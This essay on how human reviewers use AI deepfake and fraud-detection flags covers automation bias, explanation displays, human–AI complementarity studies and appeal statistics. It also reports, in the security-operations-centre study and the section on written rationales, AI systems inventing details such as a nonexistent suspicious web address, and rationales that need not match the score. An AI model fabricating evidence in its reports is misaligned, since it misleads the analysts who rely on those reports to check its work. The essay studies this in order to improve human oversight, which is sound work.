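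Research on lie detection also suggests that a person's method matters more than their occupation. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that police officers do not judge statements significantly better than laypeople, who perform at about chance. Structured methods, such as scoring a statement's content against set criteria or questioning the speaker strategically, can raise accuracy to about 70%. Reading a statement is a different task from examining a video, and most of these methods have no direct equivalent for a file. The closest equivalent is a live call in which the reviewer asks the caller to do something that a face-swapping system handles badly.

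### Two ways to misuse a flag

Unlike a person judging alone, a reviewer knows that the detector has raised a flag, and this makes two more errors possible. *Over-reliance* means accepting the detector's output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Automation bias* is the tendency that produces over-reliance.

Suppose an honest applicant films herself on a cheap phone in poor light, and the detector flags the video. The reviewer finds nothing wrong with her face, her document or the device signals, but over-relies on the flag and refuses her, assuming the system must have detected something. The detector then flags a video of a fraudster wearing another person's face. This time the reviewer under-relies on the flag, dismissing it as another glitch because the face looks natural to the reviewer, and opens the account.

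Surveys of trust cannot detect either error. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may trust a system highly without assessing its advice, or distrust it and still have to use it. People need to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

Counting how often reviewers agree with the detector is no better. At the desk, a perfect reviewer would overrule 495 of the 585 flags, or 85%, and a manager who saw only that figure might conclude that the reviewer was ignoring the system. Measuring reliance requires the ground truth for each item, and it helps to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected decisions in sequence, so each person's judgments before and after the advice can be compared.

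### When people resist advice

In the experiment by Loconte and colleagues, 373 people each judged ten short statements about events such as an operation or a car accident. Half the statements were truthful and half contained lies. Each statement appeared with a score from a supposed AI lie detector, which the researchers had invented. Scores ran from −50 (deceptive) to +50 (truthful), with scores further from zero indicating more confidence. Participants answered on the same scale. The researchers set the detector to be right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and told each group how accurate its detector was.

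The more accurate detector had an AUC of 0.90, but the final answers of people who saw its verdicts had an AUC of 0.76. (The paper's discussion mislabels these figures as accuracies.) Participants would have matched the detector if they had copied its verdicts. The weaker detector had an AUC of 0.54, and people who saw its verdicts reached 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants disagreed with the detector more when it called a statement deceptive. They then moved the answer toward "truthful" by an average of 19 points on the 100-point scale, compared with only 5 points toward "deceptive" when it called a statement truthful. The higher the detector's confidence, the further participants moved from its score.

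That last result is weaker evidence of rejection than the paper's title suggests, because part of it follows from the scale. Someone who always gives half the detector's score moves 20 points from a verdict of −40 but only 2 from a verdict of −4, while agreeing with both. Halving every score cannot explain the whole result, since it would treat accusations and clearances alike and leave the AUC unchanged. Loconte and colleagues conclude from the drop in AUC that participants also reversed some verdicts.

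The stated confidence was also uninformative because the researchers assigned it at random. High-confidence verdicts were right no more often than low-confidence ones. Participants did worse than the detector because they departed from its verdicts, but ignoring its stated confidence did not make them less accurate. The experiment therefore shows how people react to displayed confidence, but not whether a well-calibrated display would help them.

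### When people follow wrong advice

Other studies find the opposite error. Groh and colleagues studied people judging deepfake videos with a model's help. According to Soprano and colleagues, the study found that combining human and model predictions can improve performance, but that misleading model output can also push people toward wrong decisions. In a lie-detection study by von Schenk and colleagues, some participants could choose whether to see an algorithm's prediction, while others saw it automatically. Loconte and colleagues report that those who asked for the prediction were more likely to follow an accusation.

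These findings are compatible because a reviewer who gives a detector's advice some weight, but less than it deserves, will reject many correct flags and still follow some wrong ones. Which error a reviewer makes more often depends on what raises or lowers that weight.

Stated accuracy has the clearest effect, because Loconte and colleagues assigned it at random. People moved 22 points away from the weaker detector's accusations and 17 points away from the stronger one's. A higher stated accuracy makes people follow the advice more, whether or not it is right in that case, so it can replace under-reliance with over-reliance.

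The accuracy figure can also mislead reviewers. At a base rate of 1%, the desk's detector classifies 95% of all videos correctly, but only 15% of its flags are correct. A reviewer who hears that the system is "95% accurate" could easily take this as the chance that a flagged applicant is a fraudster. Telling the reviewer what share of past flags proved correct would be more useful.

Prior beliefs probably matter too, though the evidence is only correlational. Participants who thought they were better than the detector at spotting lies moved further from its verdicts. On average, even the group with the 89% detector rated its own performance slightly above the detector's. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people presume others are honest and want to avoid accusing someone falsely.

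The presumption that material is real may be weaker among people whose job requires suspicion. Before training, the intelligence analysts classed 36% of real photographs as AI-generated and missed only about 22% of the AI-generated images. The crowd workers who watched videos more often made the opposite mistake of taking fakes for real. The difference may come from the material as much as the profession, because members of the public who judged the larger set of images also did slightly worse on the real ones.

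There is less evidence on workload. In a pilot, Soprano and colleagues gave each worker eight videos and found signs that workers missed more manipulations in longer assignments, so they reduced the number to four. These workers had no detector. A tired reviewer with a detector might accept every flag or dismiss every flag, depending on which takes less effort. If a refusal requires a written justification and a clearance takes one click, tired reviewers will probably clear more cases.

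Manipulation is rarer in real cases than in any of these experiments. In the studies by Hashmi, Kamali and Loconte and their colleagues, about half the items were fake or deceptive, and in the crowd study three quarters were. At the desk, most flags are wrong, so a reviewer who learns from experience could come to distrust the detector. Someone who dismissed every flag would be right 85% of the time but would miss all 90 manipulated videos. Rarity therefore seems likely to lead experienced reviewers to rely too little on the detector, but this prediction still needs testing on people who work for weeks with manipulation this rare.

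### Do explanations help?

A common proposal is to show the reviewer why the detector raised the flag. In principle, a good explanation would help the reviewer accept correct flags and reject wrong ones.

Past attempts to improve reliance on AI give little reason to assume that explaining a flag will help. Raees and Papangelis classify such interventions, including explanations, as helping in 7 studies, hurting in 5 and having no clear effect in 6. Most participants were novices, and the tasks came from areas such as education, business and leisure, so these results are weak evidence about fraud reviewers in particular. Still, they are mixed enough that anyone who sells an explanation feature should have to show that it works.

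A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a detector's score. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, estimates how strongly each pattern that a neural network has picked out across the image affects the score. It then adds the patterns together, weighted by those estimates, and discards negative values. The resulting map shows which regions supported the detector's verdict, but not what in those regions supported it. It also leaves out regions that counted against the verdict, because their values were negative.

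*From Prediction to Explanation* (Tariq, Woo and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that adds a caption and a written account to a Grad-CAM heat map. Six people without expertise rated the combined output on a five-point scale. On average, they gave it 4.5 for usefulness, 4 for clarity and 4 for how well it conveyed the detector's reasoning. The study did not measure whether the explanations helped them judge images correctly, and it reports no comparison with people who saw only the score. The rating for conveying the detector's reasoning is especially hard to interpret, because users cannot observe that reasoning.

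One participant praised the system for identifying altered features such as "the yellow eyes (from GradCAM)". Heat maps often mark influential regions in yellow and red, so the yellow may well have come from the overlay, not the photograph. If so, the participant liked the explanation because they misread it, yet their approval would count as a success in a satisfaction rating. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge that heat maps can misrepresent what drove a detector's decision, and cite earlier research in which laypeople found them hard to interpret.

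**Written rationales.** In the same system, a detector scores the image and a language model then writes the explanation. The language model receives the image, the heat map, the caption and a description of the intended reader, but it did not make the decision it explains. Hopf, Wu and Timofte (2026) describe this two-step arrangement as common in *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection*. Such an explanation can be fluent and plausible without naming anything that affected the score. Tariq and colleagues also warn that the language model may invent details.

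Hopf and colleagues have the language model make the decision itself, using visual features from a specialised deepfake detector as well as its own. They then train it to write a rationale before its answer. This removes one gap between the explanation and the decision, but the training does not check whether the rationale is true. The model earns a format reward for giving its answer in the required structure, and a correctness reward of

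1 − |*l* − *p*|,

where *l* is the true label (1 for fake, 0 for real) and *p* is the probability of fakery that the model gives. Suppose the model describes a blurred jawline that is not there and then gives a fake image a probability of 1. It earns the full reward. Training does favour descriptions that tend to lead to correct answers, and the researchers report that meaningful rationales emerge, but a reviewer has no guarantee that a particular one is accurate.

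Asking for a rationale also makes the score less informative, because a model that writes its explanation first nearly always gives a probability close to 0% or 100%, even in doubtful cases. Hopf and colleagues therefore take their performance figures from a mode in which the model answers without a rationale. If a product displayed that score next to a written rationale, the two would come from separate runs, and the rationale would not explain the score. If it displayed the score from the explained run, the reviewer would see extreme confidence on almost every flag, and participants in the lie-detection experiment moved furthest from verdicts of that kind.

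A rationale may also lead reviewers to see what it describes, even when that isn't a sign of manipulation. A reviewer who is told that an applicant's skin looks unnaturally smooth will probably notice smooth skin, which is common in compressed phone video. The reviewer could then confidently refuse the applicant even though the flag was doubtful. How often this happens is an open question, and ratings of trust or clarity don't measure it.

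A third kind of display would list the evidence for and against manipulation, which a Grad-CAM heat map leaves out. For a flagged applicant, it might list a mismatch between lips and speech as evidence for manipulation, and an ordinary phone camera and a successful live call as evidence against it.

The closest evidence comes from the intelligence-analyst trial, which measured accuracy. Its training told analysts to look for signs of AI generation and also for anything that AI generators usually can't produce, which would point to a real photograph. But the training taught a general skill, and analysts were not shown evidence about the particular image they were judging. The trial's design also makes it impossible to separate the effect of the second instruction from that of the rest of the session. When trained and untrained analysts judged the same real photographs, the trained analysts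 were only slightly more accurate.

A direct test would give some reviewers only the flag and others the flag with both columns, using a realistic mix of correct and false flags. It would need to count over-reliance and under-reliance separately, because where most flags are wrong, a display that made reviewers more sceptical of every flag would raise overall accuracy even as it led them to clear more manipulated videos.

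## Whether human review of flags improves outcomes

Whether human review of flags helps depends on what the bank would do instead. It could have reviewers watch every video without a detector, or refuse everyone the detector flags. *Augmentation* means that a person and an AI system together do better than the person alone, and *complementarity* means that they do better than either would alone. If a regulator insists on a human decision, the bank needs only augmentation to justify using a detector. A bank deciding whether to pay for reviewers has to compare reviewers and detector together with the detector alone, which is a harder test when the detector is more accurate than the reviewers.

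### What review does at the desk

Suppose the desk's reviewer recognises 70% of manipulated videos and 80% of genuine ones. Assume also that the reviewer's errors are independent of the detector's, so a genuine video that the detector wrongly flags is no more likely than any other genuine video to look manipulated to the reviewer. The detector flags 90 manipulated videos and 495 genuine ones. Of the manipulated videos, the reviewer rejects 63 and clears 27. Of the genuine ones, the reviewer rejects 99 and clears 396. The detector failed to flag another 10 manipulated videos, so the desk misses 37 in total.

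| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Correct decisions | Harm if a miss equals 20 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 0 | 100 | 99.0% | 2,000 |
| Reviewer judges all 10,000 videos | 1,980 | 30 | 79.9% | 2,580 |
| Refuse everyone the detector flags | 495 | 10 | 95.0% | 695 |
| Reviewer judges the flagged videos | 99 | 37 | 98.6% | 839 |

Judged by correct decisions, the reviewer and the detector show complementarity, since 98.6% beats what either achieves alone. Judged by harm, the bank would do better to dismiss the reviewer. (Accepting everyone scores 99% and is plainly a bad policy, so the share of correct decisions is a poor measure when manipulation is this rare.)

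Review prevents 396 false alarms and adds 27 misses. It therefore beats the detector alone only if a miss costs less than 396/27, or about 14.7 false alarms. With *b*, *r* and *f* as before, and writing *m* and *g* for the shares of manipulated and genuine items that the reviewer recognises, the condition is

C_M / C_FA < (1 − *b*)*fg* / (*br*(1 − *m*)).

The limit depends heavily on the base rate. If a fraud ring pushes the base rate to 10%, the limit falls from 14.7 to 1.3, because the reviewer now clears 270 manipulated videos a month. Review then improves outcomes only if a miss does less than 1.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. A bank under attack may therefore need to stop letting reviewers clear flags on their own judgment, even though reviewers will probably seem more necessary than before. The limit also depends on the reviewer's skill. At the usual base rate, a reviewer who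 recognised 90% of manipulated videos would raise it to 44.

Review fails when a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. At that ratio, the bank should act on any probability of manipulation above 4.8%, but 27 of the 423 videos the reviewer clears, or 6.4%, are manipulated. The reviewer's clearance is therefore not enough to justify opening the account, though it may be enough to justify a live call instead of a refusal.

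In practice, the detector's and the reviewer's errors are unlikely to be independent. Poor light, for example, may mislead both. If the reviewer recognised only 60% of the genuine videos that the detector had flagged, the limit would fall to 11. But the fakes a detector catches may be crude ones that people also notice. If the reviewer recognised 80% of those, the limit would rise to 22. To find out which effect is larger, a bank has to test reviewers on videos its own detector flagged, not on a general set.

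Staff time also lowers the limit. If the time spent reviewing one flag is counted as a tenth as bad as a false alarm, the 585 reviews reduce the limit from 14.7 to 12.5.

Even a perfect reviewer of flagged videos would not catch the 10 manipulated videos that the detector missed. If the unflagged videos also went to the reviewer who catches 70% of manipulated videos and correctly clears 80% of genuine ones, that reviewer would catch 7 of the 10 but raise 1,881 new false alarms.

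Experiments usually show people equal numbers of real and fake items. On such a mixture, the same detector would be right 92.5% of the time, the reviewer alone 75%, and the two together, with the reviewer judging only flagged items, 81%. A pairing that makes the most correct decisions at a bank would therefore look worse than the detector alone in a laboratory, even with the same error rates. Applying a laboratory result to a bank requires separate rates for misses and false alarms.

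### Experiments across many tasks

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They registered their plan in advance, searched 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. These papers contained 106 experiments, with 370 effect sizes.

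The analysis expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, the experiments show augmentation but not complementarity (which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy).

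The average combines two opposite results. When people did better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Both results occurred under the same experimental design, in which participants saw a case, the AI's prediction and sometimes a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of case.

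On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI's help 90%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion over the AI's. This is a reasonable guess, but the two tasks differ in other ways and skill wasn't randomly assigned. Spotting fake hotel reviews is the closer match to the desk's work, because fake reviews are written to deceive and people can barely tell them from real ones. It matches only partly, because a hotel review is a short text and a reader can't ask its author for a live call.

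Most of the pooled experiments resemble flag review in form. In more than 95% of the systems, a person decided after receiving the AI's input. About 85% of the effect sizes came from choices between fixed options, and the average for those was slightly worse, at −0.27. But the analysis excluded tasks that either the person or the AI could not do alone. A video detector cannot telephone the executive who supposedly appeared in a video, so the pooled results are of little use for judging reviewers who mainly contribute evidence from outside the file.

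The results also vary so much that the average is a weak guide to any particular review desk. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation between effect sizes reflects real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. They acknowledge that the tasks researchers choose to study may not represent working systems. The comparison is also slightly biased, because the better of two measured scores is sometimes higher only by chance, but this probably accounts for little of the −0.54.

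### Whether reviewers can learn when to trust a detector

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the pooled average is too pessimistic because most participants had no chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 studies and found that a typical one gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 studies included conditions with such feedback.

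The combination of human and AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone when participants got feedback (*g* = 0.12), and slightly worse when they did not (*g* = −0.17). Neither effect differs convincingly from zero, and the evidence that the two effects differ from each other is tentative.

The pattern was stronger when the AI also explained its output. Explanations were associated with a clear loss when reviewers got no feedback (−0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11) and an apparent gain when they did (0.30, −0.18 to 0.48). This would make sense for people reviewing flags. A reviewer who read that a video was flagged for a blurred jawline, and later learned that the applicant was honest, could begin to discount blurred jawlines in videos from cheap phones. Without that feedback, the explanation would only make the flag more persuasive.

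The gain is estimated from only 24 effect sizes, though, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways that helped. Berger and colleagues checked the characteristics recorded in the original analysis and found an effect in the same direction each time, but they describe the result as correlational and call for experiments.

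Even if feedback works in experiments, a bank has trouble providing it, because it discovers some mistakes late and never discovers others. Berger and colleagues point out that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning. The bank could mix in test videos that it already knows to be genuine or manipulated, and tell reviewers the correct answer immediately.

That might teach reviewers when the detector tends to err. This is a different skill from spotting fakes by eye, for which Hashmi and colleagues found no sign that learning carried over to new videos. In three studies with case-by-case data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned over time to side with a better-performing AI, but only when the cases contained signals of when to do so.

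### Deepfake videos

The experiments closest to the desk's task used videos and voices. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2022) ran two online studies with 15,016 participants, reported in *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*. The detector they used had won the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest, so its accuracy is now of historical interest.

In the second study, each participant watched a video and set a slider that ran from complete confidence that it was a deepfake to complete confidence that it was not. The participant then saw the detector's estimated probability and could move the slider again. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, a 2025 reanalysis, counts 5,524 non-expert participants in this part of the data.

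Groh and colleagues report that people and the detector were about equally accurate but made different mistakes, and that people who saw the detector's prediction did better than people or the detector alone. Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Misinformation*, give the figures as 66% for people, 65% for the detector and 73% for the two together. By those figures, the combination achieved complementarity in a task much like flag review.

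But the 65% figure is an estimate of the detector's accuracy on a separate set of held-back videos. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the responses from the second study, puts the same detector's accuracy at 78% on the 54 videos that participants saw. People with the detector's help scored about 5 points below that, though the comparison isn't exact because the reanalysis used only some of the participants. The original claim may also hold for the pooled answers of many viewers, which can be more accurate than a typical individual's. But a bank usually has one reviewer looking at the screen, and for that reviewer the study is much better evidence of augmentation than of complementarity.

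The detector helped participants judge some videos correctly, but its wrong predictions often lowered their accuracy. The overall gain combines both effects, so it could be different at a desk where 85% of flags are wrong.

The study also supports the idea that people and detectors fail for different reasons. When Groh and colleagues altered videos in ways that disrupt how people perceive faces, people performed worse, but the detector was mostly unaffected. *Is this real?* found that its detector was far better than people at judging face images, on which people did no better than chance, while people beat a different detector on videos. The study used older detectors, so the ranking may have changed, but it suggests that a bank should compare its reviewers with its detector separately for each kind of material. The pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' data suggests that help from a detector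 is most likely to produce complementarity where reviewers already outperform the detector.

### Cloned voices on the telephone

In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) tested a way to expose cloned voices during a call. The person answering asks the caller to do something that real-time cloning software handles badly, such as whispering, speaking through a cupped hand or playing music while talking. Software then scores the response on whether the caller did the task, how many words were still intelligible and how natural the speech sounds. On ordinary speech, this score barely separated real voices from cloned ones (AUC 0.56). Averaged over the ten best tasks, the AUC was 0.89.

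In the test of human review, 91 people gave 8,372 judgments on 2,016 clips, half of them cloned. Each person decided whether a clip was real, said how confident they were, saw the software's verdict and could then change their answer. The researchers told participants the software was right 87.7% of the time.

People were right 72.6% of the time unaided and 79.4% after seeing the software's verdict. They switched their answer in 45.4% of cases (781 in all) when they had been wrong and the software was right, and in 29.8% of cases (216 in all) when they had been right and the software was wrong. Showing some participants a short reason for the verdict did not make them noticeably more likely to correct a mistake.

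The team then let the software overrule a person whenever its rescaled confidence was higher than theirs. At the setting the team highlights, people kept 56% of the decisions and accuracy reached 84.5%. The software alone scored 87.7%, so this is augmentation only, although *PITCH* presents it as humans and AI complementing each other. The researchers may have had good reasons besides accuracy to keep people in charge, including that no one can retrieve a call after wrongly cutting it off.

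One of the detailed results is also hard to explain. On ordinary speech, the overruling scheme reached 88.4%, although people alone scored 52.2% and the software had been close to chance on the full collection. The two tests used different clips, which may account for the gap. Until someone explains it, there is reason for some caution about the 84.5%.

The tasks improved people's accuracy more than the software's advice did. Without the advice, people were 52% accurate on ordinary speech, 85% when the caller spoke through a cupped hand and 89% when instrumental music was playing. The software's verdict added only about 7 points on average. This fits the argument for evidence from outside the file, since a reviewer gains more from making the caller do something new than from getting a second opinion on the same recording.

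| Task | People alone | AI alone | People who saw the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, from Vaccaro and colleagues | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs, from Vaccaro and colleagues | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Deepfake videos, from Groh and colleagues | 66% | 65% or 78% | 73% |
| Cloned voices, from Mittal and colleagues | 72.6% | 87.7% | 79.4% |

The effect of *PITCH*'s switching rates depends heavily on the base rate. In the experiment, helpful switches outnumbered harmful ones by almost four to one. At the desk, the same rates would make harmful switches outnumber helpful ones by almost ten to one, assuming the 70% and 80% describe the reviewer's judgments before learning of the flag. The reviewer would correct about 12 of the 27 manipulated videos they had wrongly cleared, but would also change their answer on about 118 of the 396 genuine videos they had rightly cleared.

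The result is 217 false alarms and about 25 misses. With a miss counted as 20 false alarms, total harm falls from 839 to about 710, since the 12 rescued misses outweigh the 118 extra false alarms. With a miss counted as 5, harm rises from 284 to about 340. So the same tendency to follow the detector helps one organisation and hurts another, and a manager can't call it over-reliance in the harmful sense without knowing the costs. (The calculation borrows switching rates from people who heard that the software was right 87.7% of the time. Reviewers who knew that most flags were wrong would presumably switch less.)

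These experiments are ageing, and *PITCH* shows how quickly that happens. Six of the nine tasks that an earlier project had tested no longer worked against the newer cloning software *PITCH* used. Some of the more recent research reuses old data, including *Beyond AI advice* and the 2025 reanalysis, which both draw on the responses that Groh and colleagues collected. *Beyond AI advice* argues for combining independent judgments instead of giving reviewers advice.

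Loconte and colleagues collected new judgments, but of written statements and with an invented detector. A proper replication would use current generators and detectors, with fakes as rare as they are in practice. The relative skill of people and detectors might be different under those conditions, but people's difficulty in knowing when to follow advice seems less likely to change.

### An AI companion in a security operations centre

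A security operations centre watches an organisation's network for intrusions. Detection software raises alerts, most of them harmless, and analysts work out which ones matter. Reviewing flags for manipulation is the same kind of job, but reviewers may have much less evidence. An analyst can often look up the device, its owner and its recent traffic, while a reviewer at an account-opening desk may know almost nothing about the applicant.

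For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in the security operations centre of a large American university, where most analysts are students. Two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. The team built an AI companion that reads an alert, queries the centre's logs and outside reputation services, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It gathered evidence that analysts would otherwise collect by hand, but it could not change anything on the network, and an analyst still closed every ticket.

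The study covers 108 tickets that six experienced analysts ran through the companion between late April and the end of July 2026. The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed. Analysts reused all or part of the text on 91% of tickets, agreed with the verdict on 67%, and kept the recommended action on 69%. They often filed the AI's investigation nearly whole, deleting only the last few sentences containing the recommended action.

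The best evidence that human review added something comes from the cases where analysts and the companion disagreed. The companion labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from the same signature, a web address pattern associated with a tunnelling service. Each alert looked odd in isolation, but the analysts knew that students at this university routinely run such tunnels, and none of the companion's tools could supply that local base rate.

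In seven cases the companion labeled an alert malicious and the analyst labeled it benign. The researchers considered one of these a clear AI error and the other six matters of judgment. In another case the companion invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst caught it by asking where the address came from.

These results don't establish that the analysts were right, because the researchers did not have anyone independently check the final verdicts. They also acknowledge that analysts who had read the AI's reasoning were not independent judges of it. When analysts disagreed with the companion, they mostly treated the alert as less serious than it had. They never added or escalated an action that the companion had not recommended. If one of the 26 alerts closed as benign was a real intrusion, the researchers would have counted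 it as a case of useful human context.

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the companion cut the time its three heaviest users spent on a ticket by 30% to 50%, but the centre had no records of how long unaided tickets took, so the comparison relies on analysts' own estimates.

One analyst's median time was 9.9 minutes, against an estimate of 10 to 20 minutes by hand, a saving of between 1% and about 50%. Another took 7.6 minutes, against an estimated 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, which is within the 20 to 30 the analyst had estimated for complex tickets but far above the 8 for routine ones. The recorded times include interruptions, so they overstate the actual working time by an unknown amount.

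Use was also voluntary, so analysts may have picked tickets they expected the companion to handle well. The study had no random assignment, the software changed during it, and the software's developers also evaluated it. Banstola and colleagues state most of these limits plainly. Their study is good evidence about what makes analysts willing to use an AI's work, but it was not designed to show whether the centre caught more intrusions.

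Analysts hardly used the companion until it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The language model could have made up the text it wrote, but it could not fake the screenshots, which came from a separate tool. After the change, analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of tickets. Only three tickets came before the change, so the comparison is anecdotal. It is still sensible to design a review screen so that reviewers can check claims quickly, provided that they then do so.

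### Analysts with media-forensics tools

The closest thing to a field evaluation of manipulation detectors comes from the Semantic Forensics programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. The programme funded tools that detect manipulated media, identify what made them and assess their purpose. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Synthetic Media Detection in Training and Operations*, Cassani, Davinroy and colleagues (2025) report on more than 100 test tasks, a baseline from over 300 human participants, and pilots with military, police and newsroom users. They work for Aptima, the company that led the programme's testing.

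The tools caught 71% of deepfake videos on average, and 47% of images with part of another picture pasted in. People judged manipulated images correctly about two-thirds of the time and AI-generated text 48% of the time. The tools generally did better than people, including on most tests of propaganda tactics.

Cassani and colleagues scored the tools and the people separately, and users gave feedback in the pilots. These results don't establish their conclusion that integrated teams can outperform either people or tools working alone. Separate scores can show that people and tools could complement each other, if they fail on different items, but only a joint score can show that a team did better than either alone. For future training, the researchers recommend measures of joint performance, such as how often a team detects and corrects a system's errors.

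The pilots do describe the problems professionals have with such tools. Users often didn't know which detector suited which file, so they ran all of them. Early versions merged the outputs into a single confidence score, which confused people when the detectors disagreed. Users preferred separate results, each with an explanation. Police and intelligence users also wanted to trace and annotate the evidence, while journalists wanted speed.

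These findings concern preference, not accuracy. Another reason to show each detector's result separately is that a merged score can hide a detection by the only detector built for face-swapping when four unsuitable ones found nothing.

### Why appeal reversals are not error rates

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on how online platforms handle content, requires many platforms to publish how many complaints they receive about their moderation decisions and how many decisions they then reverse. The reversal rate doesn't measure how often the original decisions were wrong, because it covers only decisions that people complained about.

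The desk example shows why this fails. After review, the bank refuses 162 applicants, of whom 99 are honest. If 35 of the honest applicants and 5 of the fraudsters appeal, and the appeals team reverses the decision for 28 of the honest applicants and 2 of the fraudsters, the bank can report that it reversed 75% of appealed decisions, or 19% of all refusals. But 61% of the refusals were wrong. Neither reported figure includes the 37 fraudsters the bank missed, because they were able to open accounts and had no reason to appeal.

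The reversal rate also depends on who appeals. If the bank made its appeal form so tedious that only 8 honest applicants with excellent documents completed it, and all 8 won, the rate would rise to 100% without any change in the original decisions. On a platform, a business that depends on its account for income will probably contest a removal more often than someone who posted a clip for fun. People who report a deepfake can also appeal if the platform leaves it up, but a deepfake that nobody suspects won't be reported.

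A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer misjudged the facts. The user may have supplied new evidence, the policy may have changed, or the second reviewer may be wrong. When the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up an AI-generated video of a campaigner, it disagreed with Meta about what to do with the video. That case would be counted the same way in a tally of reversals as a genuine clip mistaken for a fake.

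Reversal data can still be useful within one organisation. A sudden jump in successful appeals against one detector's flags is a good reason to investigate that detector. To estimate an error rate, the organisation would have to randomly sample all its decisions, including uncontested ones and items nobody flagged, and establish the ground truth for each.

### Harm prevented

None of these studies measured harm prevented. Groh, Mittal and their colleagues measured accuracy in their experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues pooled measures of accuracy, error and quality. Banstola and colleagues measured reuse and speed and asked analysts for their opinions. Cassani and colleagues measured the accuracy of tools and people, and otherwise relied on user feedback. Appeal data are counts of successful complaints.

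Accuracy is a usable proxy for harm only if the base rate and the harm done by each kind of error are also known. At the desk, those figures determine whether the same reviewer is worth employing. Speed is an even weaker proxy, because a team that closes tickets in half the time may be using the time saved to investigate properly, as one of the university's analysts reported doing, or may be overlooking intrusions.

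A bank could measure harm more directly. It could randomly assign flagged applicants either to a reviewer or to an automatic request for a live call, then compare later fraud losses and the number of honest people who gave up or went elsewhere. Refused applicants would be difficult to assess because they never get the chance to commit fraud or prove honest. The bank would need to offer a random portion of them a stronger check, such as a branch visit, and some would not turn up. Without this follow-up, the bank may not know that a reviewer is clearing 27 manipulated videos a month, which is a large and costly error.

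## Who judges first, who breaks ties and which cases are reviewed

An organisation can change what review achieves without replacing its detector or its reviewers. It can change who judges first, what each of them sees, and which cases reach a person at all. There are four main arrangements:

- The reviewer sees the detector's output and then decides.
- The reviewer commits to a judgment, then sees the output and may revise.
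- The reviewer and the detector judge independently, and a second person decides when they disagree.
- Software handles most cases and sends only selected ones to a person.

A bank can combine them, for example by sending only flagged videos to people and asking two people to judge each one.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Reviewers usually see the AI's advice before they judge a case, which encourages over-reliance and may also make them less willing to admit doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with about 850 participants, the share of questions on which people suspended judgment was 30 percentage points lower when AI advice was available. Accuracy was 17 points lower, or 11 when there was something at stake. The loss of accuracy depends on how good the advice was, so it is a poor guide to other systems. The drop in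 suspended judgment is more worrying for a bank, because a reviewer who admits to being unsure can ask for a live call.

The obvious remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this on a task unlike fraud review. In the study, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

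When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people followed the suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% across the three slower designs. They chose the correct ingredient 8% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately and 27% of the time with the slower designs. People with no AI got 49% of the same pictures right, so wrong suggestions made people much less accurate even with the slower designs.

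Accuracy over all the pictures hardly changed (56% and 57%). The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so a gain of 19 points on those pictures should have added nearly 5 points to the total. People seem to have lost most of this gain by also departing from more of the correct suggestions, though that is an inference from the averages. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *ContextBuddy* that slowing people down when they review intrusion alerts may cause under-reliance, particularly among experienced analysts who already distrust the AI.

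Participants also rated the slower designs as more complex. On the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking did significantly better with these designs when the AI was wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is stronger evidence for making people think first in general than for having them commit to an answer first.

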